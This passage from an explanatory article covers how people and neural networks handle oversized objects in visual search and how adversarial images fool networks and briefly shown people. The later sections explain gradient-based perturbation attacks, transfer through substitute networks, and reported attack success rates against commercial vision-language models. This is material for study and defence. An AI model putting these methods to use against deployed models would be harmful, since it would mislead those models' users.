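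When Lago and colleagues instructed people to search for longer, three quarters of the small-target misses disappeared and false alarms did not increase, so the misses had not been helping people avoid false alarms. Stopping sooner did save time, which matters to radiologists, who according to Eckstein typically spend up to about four minutes on a case. But someone who has covered half an image and believes they have covered most of it hasn't knowingly traded accuracy for speed. In his talk, Eckstein called the failure to see the giant toothbrush "sort of a rational strategy", but presented the radiologists' misses as a limitation of human vision that AI could help make up for. Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals* and found that computer aids help more with small targets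 in stacks.

An experimenter could run a similar test for giant objects by telling people to report targets of any size in scenes that also contain oversized look-alikes. If people then found more giant toothbrushes but also mistook more brooms for toothbrushes, the misses would be a by-product of a strategy that reduces false alarms. Finding more toothbrushes without mistaking more brooms for them would be evidence against the by-product argument.

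### When the rare case is the one that matters

A strategy can work well on average and still fail where failure does the most harm. In the invented example, the odds were 8 to 1 against the giant toothbrush, so a person who wants to make the fewest errors should ignore it. But if a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, the person should report the toothbrush.

Finding a toothbrush is rarely that important. But a baggage screener might see a gun so small that it looks like a toy, again with odds of 8 to 1 against its being real. A false alarm would take a few minutes to check and a miss could lead to deaths, so the screener should open the suitcase. Dismissing the gun because real guns are larger would be a serious mistake, even if the same habit works well at home.

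Professionals don't seem to compensate fully for a target's rarity, even when missing it is harmful. According to *Mammography to tomosynthesis*, radiologists are more likely to miss abnormalities when these are rare, though a missed cancer is just as harmful when few patients have one.

Eckstein and colleagues reply that people learn to expect giant targets after repeated exposure and then miss fewer of them, as the students seemed to do in the last block of trials. The researchers contrast this with most networks of the time, which did not keep learning from what they detected after training.

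In the invented calculation, adapting means revising the factor for size. A third of the targets in the experiment were mis-scaled, so for a student who knew this, the factor would be (1/3)/(1/5), or about 1.7, and a giant size would be slight evidence for the toothbrush. If oversized phones became equally common, the same revision would raise the odds that the keyboard is a phone from 1:100 to more than 3:1. People who adapt should therefore start to make the false alarms that the strategy used to prevent. The paper doesn't report whether the students' false alarms rose in the last block, and they might not have risen anyway, because no look-alikes were added to the scenes.

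Even if the improvement in that one block is real, adaptation helps only with targets that have stopped being rare. The students could adapt because there were several giant objects within 42 trials and they noticed most of them. A screener may come across one tiny gun in a career, and if they miss it, they may never find out. Their employer could plant tiny guns in suitcases until screeners stopped dismissing them because of their size, but the screeners would then open more suitcases with toys in them.

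## Whether newer networks expect objects to have their usual size

Since 2017, researchers have built networks that combine information about an object and its surroundings before naming the object. At least one of these networks, like people, does worse when the object is too large for the scene. The phrase "humans, but not deep neural networks" is therefore no longer true of networks in general, though it may still hold for object detectors. For vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, the evidence comes from related tasks, not searches for giant objects.

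To say that a network "expects" the usual size means here only that its answers change when an object's size doesn't fit the scene.

### Finding, noticing and judging

Suppose a photograph shows a toothbrush 72 centimetres long, lying two metres from the camera. An observer might do any of these things:

- find the toothbrush, by reporting that there is one
- notice that it is unusually large
- judge its size or distance correctly, for example by saying that it is farther away than the soap

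Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others, because an object's size in a picture depends on both its real size and its distance. The giant toothbrush covers about 20 degrees of the camera's view, the same as an 18-centimetre toothbrush half a metre away. A network that only matched shapes could find the toothbrush without detecting that its size was unusual. A network that relied heavily on usual sizes might find it but estimate that it was half a metre from the camera. A person might miss it in a one-second search, then notice its odd size as soon as somebody pointed it out.

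The 2017 experiment tested only finding, and its detectors had no way to report an odd size.

### The same network as classifier and as detector

Even in search tasks, the result depends on the kind of network. Nicholson and Prinz (2022), in *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, showed this using one to eight simple items on a black background, without a scene. The target might be a red vertical bar among green ones, or a 2 among 5s. People usually become slower or less accurate at such searches as items are added.

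The researchers started with VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They kept the layers that extract visual features fixed and retrained only the last layers, to classify each display as "target present" or "target absent". They also used VGG16 as the first stage of a Faster R-CNN detector, which they trained to draw boxes around the items.

| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
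|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 as a classifier | 99.5% | 97.1% | 89.8% | 79.3% |
| VGG16 inside a detector | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Like people, the classifier got worse with more items, but the detector didn't. Even when the researchers limited the detector to 100 candidate regions and required almost perfect boxes, it found 98.5% of the targets among eight items.

A classifier condenses the whole display into one answer, so evidence about the target gets mixed with evidence about everything else. A detector scores many regions separately, so seven extra items only add seven regions to score. The evaluation also favoured the detector, which got credit for any box that covered the target, whereas the classifier had to be right about displays without a target too.

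Classifiers don't have to show this limit. Nicholson and Prinz trained the same kinds of classifier on the search displays alone, without first training them on photographs, and these were nearly perfect at almost every number of items. The decline therefore came from reusing features learned on other pictures. Classifiers also became less accurate on photographs with more objects when the target was a person, a chair or a car, but not when it was a dog or a cat.

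Someone who had tested only the classifier might have concluded that networks search like people, while testing only the detector would have led them to the opposite conclusion. The study didn't vary the size of objects or the scene around them, but this difference is also a reason not to generalize from how one network handles giant toothbrushes. A network that receives each object as a separate crop, stretched to a standard size, has almost no way of telling that the object is too large for the room unless it combines the crop with the rest of the picture.

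### People and networks naming enlarged objects

The most direct evidence on size comes from Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*. They rendered 15,773 images of 36 kinds of household object in virtual apartments. In 5,858 of them, they made one object two, three or four times its original size and changed nothing else. In others, they floated the object 25 centimetres above its support or put it in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom. In a further set, they replaced the whole background with grey or random dots.

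The team recruited 400 people online for each experiment. A box showed where the object would appear, the image followed for 200 milliseconds, and the person typed one word to name it. An answer counted as correct if it matched one from other people who had seen the object in its normal setting with unlimited time.

The box showed people where to look, so they didn't have to search. They still named enlarged objects less accurately than normal ones, although larger objects are generally easier to recognize. This supports the idea that a wrong size interferes with identifying an object, not only with deciding where to look. The experiment differs from the giant-target one, where people could miss an object because they didn't know where to look.

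Bomatter and colleagues also built a network, CRTNet, that uses context deliberately. It receives the object as a crop and the whole scene as a second image, and processes them separately at first. It then compares the crop with 49 parts of the scene, in six rounds, and computes a probability for each label. From the crop alone it computes a second set of probabilities, along with a number *p* between 0 and 1 for how far to trust them. The final answer is a weighted average:

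final probability = *p* × (probability from the crop) + (1 − *p*) × (probability from crop and scene)

Suppose a mug is larger than the kettle next to it. The crop alone might give "mug" a probability of 0.9, and the crop and scene together only 0.3. If *p* is 0.8, the final probability is 0.78, and the network probably still answers "mug". If the crop is blurry and *p* is 0.3, the final probability drops to 0.48. (These numbers are invented.)

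Enlarging the object lowered CRTNet's accuracy, as it did people's, and the drop was greater for objects that were small in the image. So a deep network can show this effect, even though the three detectors didn't show it.

It is less clear how closely CRTNet's behaviour resembles people's. Across 12 conditions (six kinds of scene, each with smaller and larger objects), its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.73 for a version of Faster R-CNN. But the correlation was also 0.89 when the team restricted CRTNet to the crop alone. That version had little if any information about the object's size relative to the room, so a high correlation doesn't show that a network uses relative size. Part of the correlation may arise because people and networks both do better with larger objects.

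A second test in the same paper separates the networks more clearly. It uses photographs in which researchers had cut out an object and pasted it into another scene. These are accuracies for objects about two degrees in size:

| Observer | Original photograph | Pasted into the wrong kind of scene |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.8% | 22.3% |
| CRTNet | 78.4% | 41.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, told where the object is | 44.3% | 20.1% |
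| DenseNet, which sees only the crop | 45.4% | 39.7% |

DenseNet's accuracy fell by only about six points, so rough edges from the pasting can't explain much of the fall in the other networks. Faster R-CNN was one of the three detectors in the 2017 study, and here its accuracy fell by more than half. The team had adapted it to name an object at a given location, so it isn't quite the same network. Still, its steady probabilities for giant toothbrushes probably don't mean that it ignored the surroundings altogether. It may have used them to work out what kinds of object were likely, but not how large those objects should be.

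### Vision-language models and objects that don't belong

A vision-language model typically cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and generates an answer from all the patches and the question together. The model doesn't have to isolate an object or resize it to a standard size, so the scene can easily affect what it calls the object.

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in six models. They took photographs of ordinary scenes, such as an office with a laptop, and used an image generator to replace one object with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. As a control, they also replaced the object with another of the same kind, such as a different laptop. Each model received the object's coordinates and had to name the object.

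The models correctly named about 80% of the original objects and of the replacements of the same kind. For other replacements, they were correct about 50% of the time when the object fitted the scene well, and about 40% when it fitted moderately or badly. A poorer fit therefore seems to lower accuracy by about ten percentage points. The larger drop, from 80% to 50%, must have another cause, perhaps that the new objects were less common or had names that were harder to match.

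Adding a moderate amount of visual noise to an object's surroundings improved the models' accuracy in most conditions, possibly because it made the object stand out. Accuracy kept rising with heavier noise only for objects that fitted the scene badly, which suggests that the scene had been causing the models to misname them.

In one small model, Merlo and colleagues examined the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. The model gave more weight to objects that fitted badly, even when it then misnamed them. So the mismatch seems to affect the model's processing even when it doesn't show in the answer. But nobody tested whether the model could report that an object didn't belong, and extra weight is much weaker evidence that it detected the mismatch than a correct report would be.

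These results show that the models use scenes to decide what an object is. They are not evidence about how the models treat objects of the wrong size, because the team chose replacements similar in real-world size to the original objects.

Such models do not all use scenes in the same way, either. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) had two models identify 2,392 objects in their normal surroundings, choosing from eight names each time, and then repeated the test with everything but the object covered in grey. Without the surroundings, accuracy rose from 62% to 71% for LLaVA 1.5 and fell from 91% to 76% for InternVL3.5. If two models differ this much on objects that belong in their scenes, a result for giant objects in one model may not hold for another.

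### When the usual size misleads

A model that has learned the usual sizes of objects may apply them to a picture where those sizes are wrong. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) report errors of this kind in *SPATIALAB*, which tested more than 25 models on 1,400 questions about cluttered everyday images. Of those questions, 252 were about size and scale.

| Questions on size and scale | Best model | People |
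|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| Answer in the model's or person's own words | 44.1% | 65.5% |

Wasi and colleagues describe a model that judged a door to be taller than a truck although the truck in the image had been scaled down. They report similar mistakes with toy miniatures and with a very small airplane next to a person. A model that relied on the usual sizes of objects instead of the picture would be expected to make such mistakes. However, the paper doesn't count them, so we can't tell from the low scores how often models relied on usual sizes. Some of the errors may have occurred because the questions required fine measurement.

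Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, isolated a simpler rule, that whatever looks larger is nearer. They rendered a tunnel containing two plain objects, each a ball or a cube, and asked which was closer to the camera. They kept the distances fixed and varied the sizes, making the farther object from one third to three times as wide as the nearer one. The score is the average probability a model gave to the correct answer, so guessing scores about 0.5.

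| Model | Farther object smaller | Farther object larger |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.609 | 0.553 |
| Molmo-7B after 2 million spatial training examples | 0.888 | 0.643 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.530 | 0.487 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B after 2 million spatial training examples | 0.895 | 0.689 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.804 | 0.743 |

Extra training made Molmo and NVILA better at the task overall but also widened the gap between the two columns. Part of the widening is unavoidable, since a model that is nearly guessing has little accuracy to lose. But RoboRefer, which has the same base as NVILA, was trained on more than 20 million examples, some with depth measurements. It scores well and has a small gap, so a model can evidently do well without relying so heavily on apparent size.

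Balls and cubes have no usual size, so this isn't the mistake with the truck. But a model that took "looks large" to mean "is near" could place a giant toothbrush close to the camera, where a toothbrush of normal size would look just as large. The model would then find the toothbrush easily and have no basis for classifying it as unusual.

Stronger models may avoid such errors, especially if they reason before answering. In the main version of the tunnel test, the misleading cue was height in the picture, which usually indicates distance because farther objects on the ground appear higher up. GPT-5.2 answered 61.3% of these questions correctly by default and 95.3% with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.9% and did no worse when height was misleading. Min and colleagues did not report either model's results on the version with misleading sizes, and newer models have since replaced both.

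### A test on giant targets

None of these studies tested networks on searching a scene for an object that may be giant. The original images may be in current models' training data, so a test would be safer with newly rendered scenes, and it should use more than the original 42. If a network missed 16% of normal targets and 29% of mis-scaled ones, as people did, an experimenter would need roughly 160 scenes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (fewer if the same scenes appear in both versions).

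Each scene should come in all the versions the students saw, and some extra scenes should contain a giant comb but no toothbrush. Every observer would decide whether the picture contains a toothbrush, with no hint about sizes. For a vision-language model, the experimenter could compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For a detector, the experimenter should use the highest probability of "toothbrush" anywhere in the picture. Matching each network's false alarm rate to people's would make the hit rates comparable.

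The most informative comparison is between mis-scaled targets and equally large targets in enlarged scenes. A network that finds 75% of the mis-scaled targets and 95% of the others, with equal false alarms, is probably using relative size much as people do. If it finds both equally often, two questions would help explain why: is anything in the picture an unusual size, and is the toothbrush nearer than the soap? Both should come after the search so that they don't reveal the change in size. A network that calls the toothbrush huge and places it correctly has learned its usual size, but this doesn't make it miss more mis-scaled targets. One that calls the toothbrush normal and places it too near has mistaken the extra size for closeness.

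People should take the test twice, once with the original one-second limit and once with no limit. A model that reasons at length before answering is more like a person with unlimited time. If people with unlimited time also find nearly every giant toothbrush, a perfect score from such a model would not show that it differs from them.

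## What makes an image adversarial, and for whom

Eckstein and colleagues needed a theory of how people search before they could make pictures that people would get wrong. An attacker needs only a network's weights to make it give wrong answers, because a program can calculate from them which small changes to a photograph will change the network's answer. In the best-known example, a classifier confidently labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see.

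OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote it and had coined the term a few years earlier, acknowledges in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that researchers have no standard definition. He adds that under his own definition, the attack doesn't have to succeed. If it did, networks would get every adversarial example wrong by definition, and measuring their error rate would be pointless.

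### Two definitions that exclude people

Many people define adversarial examples more narrowly, either as images with a change that people can't notice or as images that people and the network label differently. Elsayed and colleagues reject both definitions because they wanted to know whether adversarial images for people exist, and either definition would have ruled them out from the start.

Suppose a man calls a photograph a cat and the altered version a dog. His answers show that the two look different to him, so he has noticed the change in at least that sense, and the image fails the first definition. It also fails the second, which requires answers that differ from people's, because here people are giving the answers.

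Elsayed and colleagues therefore measure mistakes against the correct answer, which is easy to establish in arithmetic but harder for photographs. A hurried person may say that 8,051 is prime, but it is 83 × 97, so "prime" is a mistake no matter how many people say it.

### How a program finds the perturbation

In training, a program adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on a photograph. In an attack, it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the photograph. For a targeted perturbation, the penalty is again −log *p*, but *p* is now the probability on the label the attacker wants, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. The program repeats three steps:

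1. For every pixel value, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty. (These slopes together are the gradient.)
2. It moves each value a little in the direction that lowers the penalty.
3. If a value is now more than ε away from where it started, it moves the value back to the limit.

Elsayed and colleagues mostly used an ε of 32, so a pixel with a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 88 to 152. Suppose the program changes the value in steps of 4, and more red makes "dog" more likely. The value rises to 124, then 128, and reaches the limit of 152 after eight steps. But the other pixels are changing too, so the direction may reverse on the way. If that happens at 140, the value goes back down to 136. The pixel's green and blue values have their own ranges.

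Changing one pixel makes almost no difference, but a picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that moving any one of them by a single level in the right direction adds 0.0001 to the logarithm of the odds of "dog". Moving them all adds about 15, enough to turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against into more than 3,000 to 1 in favour. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, typically adding or subtracting only about 0.04. Real networks don't add up their inputs this simply, but the comparison helps to explain why random noise fools networks far less often than adversarial perturbations do, even when the noise is much larger, a finding described in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016).

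### Transfer, and images with no original

The calculation requires the network's weights, which companies often keep secret. Attackers get around this because a perturbation computed for one network often fools others. According to Elsayed and colleagues, this transfer can occur between networks with different designs or training photographs, and even from a network to a quite different kind of program. OpenAI explains that an attacker can train a substitute on the secret network's answers and attack the substitute. Perturbations computed for several networks at once transfer better than those computed for one. An experimenter who wants to fool people also has to rely on transfer, because nobody can read the equivalent of weights out of a brain.

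Unlike a perturbed photograph, a fooling image is a synthetic pattern that looks like no object to people but that a network labels with confidence. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) introduces the paper that gave these images their name, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen et al., 2015). A fooling image need not have an original, so there may be no change for ε to limit and no earlier label to compare with. An ImageNet classifier also has no "none of these" label, so its mistake is to give any label high confidence.

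A person asked whether some black and yellow stripes are a school bus or a penguin can work out the expected answer without seeing a bus. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to experiments on people that used synthetic patterns or obvious changes. People who choose the network's label for such an image may only be making a good guess about what others would choose.

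### Whose label is correct

Elsayed and colleagues treat the label people gave the original photograph as the correct label for the perturbed version, assuming that the perturbation is too small to turn the object into something else. They acknowledge that a perturbed image is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, so what was in front of the camera can't fully determine what the image shows. Goodfellow thinks human labels may be the best available approximation to the truth without defining it.

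The rule works for the panda, but it works less well when a perturbation hides the object. Suppose a perturbation smears the face of a cat that is hard to tell from a dog without it, and people then answer "dog" half the time. Those answers count as mistakes under the rule, but a grey square over the face would have caused them too, because people have lost information and nothing has made the cat look like a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this concern about perturbations as large as 32. An experimenter can address it by aiming perturbations at different animals. If people say "dog" more often when the target is a dog than when it is a sheep, the perturbation is doing more than hiding the cat.

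A perturbation within the limit on ε could also turn the picture into a picture of something else. If the picture showed a plain grey wall with a pixel value of 120, a program could draw an easily visible dog on it by darkening some pixels to 88 and lightening the rest to 152. A person who then said "dog" would be describing the image correctly, but the answer would count as wrong under the rule.

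Elsayed and colleagues guard against this by relying on people with unlimited time, who generally still see the original object. But if a perturbation changed these people's answers, it would count as having changed the object, so they could never be fooled. This is the same problem the rejected definitions had, but limited to careful viewers. Elsayed and colleagues accept that any attempt to fool such viewers will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

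The rule works best when a perturbation only biases hurried viewers. Suppose people with unlimited time always say "cat", while people who see the picture for 65 milliseconds say "cat" 80% of the time for the original and 70% for the perturbed version. The careful viewers then supply the correct label, and the hurried viewers make the mistakes. But about 20 of every 30 mistakes on the perturbed version would probably have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which. "Fooled" therefore means something weaker for hurried viewers than for a classifier that mislabels the image every time.

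### Why such images exist

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. Let *y* be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let a feature *f* be any number calculated from an image, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if *y* × *f* is positive on average. It is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that relationship by choosing the worst allowed perturbation for each image. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

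To test this, the team took small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then treated that label as correct. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like mislabelled photographs. The team trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary photographs with the right labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

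| Training images | Accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues | Accuracy, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, with a random new label | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, with the same new label for all of a class | 43.7% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score 10%. In the last row, the features people can see in the training images predict the wrong class, so a network that had learned only from those features should score below 10%. The perturbations must contain something that helps identify real objects. This also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs will pick up similar features.

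Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the more ordinary fact that classifiers make mistakes when photographs contain random noise. Their example uses pictures with 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a picture by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of these noisy versions wrong, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. With *z* as in the formula for d′, the nearest mistake is then at

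distance = −0.1 × z(0.01) = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23

The adversarial image is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy version is. Spread evenly over all the values, the adversarial change is about one level on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 25 for the noise. Noise is inefficient because it moves the picture in thousands of directions at once, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary.

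The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found mistakes at roughly the predicted distance from most test photographs. They also use a theorem showing that, for any boundary, at least half of the *noisy* pictures lie within that distance of a mistake. The theorem doesn't cover the clean originals, so it doesn't quite prove that any classifier that errs under noise must have adversarial images close to ordinary photographs.

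People also make mistakes in noise, so by this argument they probably have adversarial images too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks. According to Ilyas and colleagues, whether people share a network's adversarial images depends on whether they use any of the same features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that they might, because some non-robust features could be small parts of things people look at, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

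The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns what a perturbation changes and the other how large it has to be, and neither has to cover every case. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and tested them on perturbations that fooled the original. With an ε of 1, about half of the perturbations had almost no effect on the copies, so that half probably exploited quirks of the original network. With an ε of 8, almost none were of this kind. Elsayed and colleagues used an ε of 32 and computed each perturbation for ten networks together, so their perturbations very likely exploited features the networks share, which have a better chance of affecting people.

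Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can change one by slightly changing many others. In small artificial networks, more overlap generally did make attacks more effective. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this idea with non-robust features. When he trained such networks on perturbed inputs, they dropped exactly the 70 features, out of 100, to which he had given a weak signal. This is unsurprising, since a perturbation can swamp features that weak, and nobody has yet shown it in a full-sized network.

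### How vulnerable current models are

Vision-language models are still easy to fool. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) perturbed photographs so that commercial models would describe a target picture instead, such as a market scene. They computed the perturbations on three public networks and relied on them transferring to the commercial models. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the commercial model's description and a description of the target picture above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

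| ε | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 40% | 53% | 48% |
| 12 | 64% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 16 | 77% | 82% | 81% | 81% |

Even the largest of these perturbations is half the size of those that Elsayed and colleagues showed to people. The perturbations also reduced the models' average accuracy on questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%. Reasoning did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a lot of it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an updated version of the panda, a perturbed photograph that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog.

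Some models appear to resist adversarial images better than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates of about 2% against one small open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, and at least 26% against another, FastVLM. But a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Against GPT-5.4, one older method that Nie and colleagues tried had a success rate of 2.3%, while their own method's was 77.2%. A measured success rate is therefore only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

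The problem of choosing the correct label also affects these figures. When Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations to make them visible, they found outlines related to the target pictures. If a photograph of a street now contains a very faint market stall, a model that mentions only the stall is partly right, but it should also have mentioned the street.

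## The experiment on people who saw adversarial images briefly

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that people use some of the features that different networks share. If so, a perturbation that transferred well between networks should affect people too. They perturbed photographs until ten classifiers mislabelled them, then flashed the altered photographs to 38 people, who chose between two labels.

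The photographs showed three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The team perturbed each photograph until the classifiers labelled it as the other category in its pair, for example labelling a cat as a dog.

### How the team made the pictures

To attack ten classifiers together, Elsayed and colleagues combined the classifiers' probabilities for the target label into one number, using a geometric mean. The program multiplies the ten probabilities, takes the tenth root, and rescales the result so that the combined probabilities of all possible labels add up to 1. The penalty is −log of that number.

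With an ordinary average, the program could score well even if one classifier gave "dog" a very low probability. Suppose nine classifiers give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.001. Raising the tenth to 0.01 would lift the ordinary average only from 0.810 to 0.811, but it would lift the geometric mean (before rescaling) from 0.46 to 0.57. Because the program uses the geometric mean, it keeps adjusting the picture to change the output of whichever classifier still labels it a cat.

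The slides for a talk on the experiment, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), include an example of the effect of attacking more classifiers. The team made several perturbed versions of one cat photograph and tested each on two networks not used in the attack. When the program had attacked a single classifier, both networks still classified the image as a cat. With five classifiers, one network classified it as a dog, and with ten, both did.

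The team also didn't want the program to waste changes on fine detail near the edges of a picture, which people looking at the middle can't see. So they put a blurring step in front of each network. For every point in the picture, this step calculates the angle between that point and the centre of gaze, then removes any detail too fine for the eye to resolve at that angle, according to measurements on macaques. People sat 61 cm from a picture about 15 cm wide, so the middle of each side was 7 degrees from the centre and the corners were 10 degrees away. The program can trace its slopes back through the blur to the original pixels, and any detail the blur removes has a slope of almost zero.

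The blur probably did not matter much. In later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, found no reliably strong increase in the effect on people when they added blur.

At each step, the program changes every colour value by this rule:

new value = clip(old value − 2 × sign(slope))

The sign of the slope is 1 or −1, so each step moves every value by two levels, however steep the slope. "Clip" limits the total change to ε. With an ε of 32, a value needs at least 16 steps to reach the limit. If no value had reached it by the end, the team scaled up the whole perturbation until the largest change equalled ε.

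Before any of this, the researchers squeezed the colour values of each photograph into the range from 40 to 215, so that a change of up to 40 levels could not push a value below 0 or above 255. They did the same to the unperturbed photographs, so every image in the experiment had about two thirds of the usual contrast.

Finally, the team used a photograph only if all ten classifiers labelled the original correctly, and kept its perturbed version only if all ten gave it the target label. They also removed photographs in which colour or brightness revealed the correct class. For example, they removed cat and dog pictures with large green lawns or fields, because almost all of these showed dogs.

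### What the people did

Each session covered one pair of categories, such as cat and dog. In each trial, a person looked at a cross for half a second to a second, and then a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten masks, which were patterns of random high-contrast dots, followed for 20 milliseconds each. Masks cut short the processing that would otherwise continue after a picture disappears. The person then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons to choose a category. Answering quickly did not make the next trial start sooner.

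The short exposure had a statistical purpose as well as a biological one. People with plenty of time hardly ever confuse cats and dogs, so a perturbation that biased them slightly towards "dog" would not show in their answers. At 63 milliseconds, they make mistakes even with unperturbed photographs, so a slight bias can show up as a few more mistakes.

The participants came from the researchers' own institute, but none worked on projects with the team. Each completed between 140 and 950 trials. A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues wondered whether some errors came from pressing the wrong button by accident, because the team randomly assigned labels to buttons for each session. The published paper mentions labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback. Accidental presses should in any case be equally common for every kind of picture, so they would make a difference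 between two kinds harder to find.

### Four conditions

| Condition | What people saw | ε | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| image | An unperturbed photograph | – | To measure how often people err just because the picture is brief |
| adv | A photograph perturbed towards the other label in the pair | 32 | To see whether errors increase |
| flip | A photograph with its own adversarial perturbation added upside down | 32 | To check whether any pattern of this strength and texture would cause as many errors |
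| false | A photograph of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed towards one of the two labels | 40 | To check whether the perturbation does more than spoil the picture |

A perturbation with an ε of 32 is visible on a screen. The team chose such a large value to improve the chance of an effect.

People might do worse in the adv condition than in the image condition simply because the picture has been altered. The flip condition tests this by turning the perturbation upside down, which keeps the same changes and the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns but means they no longer line up with the photograph. If alteration alone explains the difference, people should make as many errors with flipped perturbations as with adversarial ones.

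The false condition is a stronger test because neither answer is right. Suppose a person has to call an airplane a cat or a dog, and the team has perturbed it towards "dog". If the perturbation only makes the airplane harder to recognize, the person has no reason to prefer "dog". The team aimed half of these pictures at each label, so somebody who always pressed "dog" would choose the target half the time. If people choose the target more often than that, the perturbation affected their choice. For this condition, the team kept pictures that fooled at least seven of the ten classifiers.

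### What the networks did

The ten classifiers failed on every adversarial picture, but only because the team had thrown away the pictures on which any of them succeeded. A more informative test used two other networks. One was a ResNet V2 50, and the other was an Inception V3 that its makers had trained partly on perturbed images, which makes it a robust network. These are the percentages of pictures that each labelled correctly:

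| Network and condition | Cats and dogs | Spiders and snakes | Broccoli and cabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50, image | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| ResNet V2 50, flip | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| ResNet V2 50, adv | 8.7% | 9.4% | 13% |
| Robust Inception V3, image | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Robust Inception V3, flip | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Robust Inception V3, adv | 6.0% | 6.9% | 17% |

The near-perfect scores on unperturbed photographs overstate the networks' general ability, because the pictures came from ImageNet's training set and had already passed the team's filter. Accuracy did fall sharply on the adversarial pictures, by about as much for the robust network as for the ordinary one.

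Most of the test networks' errors were the ones the team intended. Depending on the pair, the networks gave the target label to between 57% and 89% of the adversarial pictures. The lowest figure is for ResNet V2 50 on vegetables. It labelled 13% of those pictures correctly, so it must have given the remaining 30% some third label, an option people did not have.

Elsayed and colleagues write that flipped perturbations changed the test networks' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images, but that figure counts only switches to the target label. Flipped perturbations also lowered overall accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Because they do some damage but rarely push a network towards the target, they are a reasonable control for damage in general.

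### What the people answered

In the false condition, people chose the target label significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. The paper shows the rates in a bar chart but doesn't give the numbers.

People called an image of an airplane a dog more often when Elsayed and colleagues had altered it to make networks label it "dog" than when the target label was "cat". Another reviewer of their paper suggested that people might have confused the labels because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That resemblance could explain why people mistake cats for dogs in general, but not why their answers about the airplane depended on the target label.

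The filter could also have affected which photographs were aimed at each label. If photographs of foxes passed it more easily when the program aimed them at "dog" than at "cat", the pictures aimed at "dog" would include more foxes, which people would tend to call dogs even without any perturbation. The team's printed examples show the same photograph aimed at each label. If they used every photograph both ways, this problem disappears, and even if they didn't, it is probably small.

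When the right answer was available, people were less accurate on average with adversarial pictures than with unperturbed or flipped ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), includes a count of the people who showed each difference:

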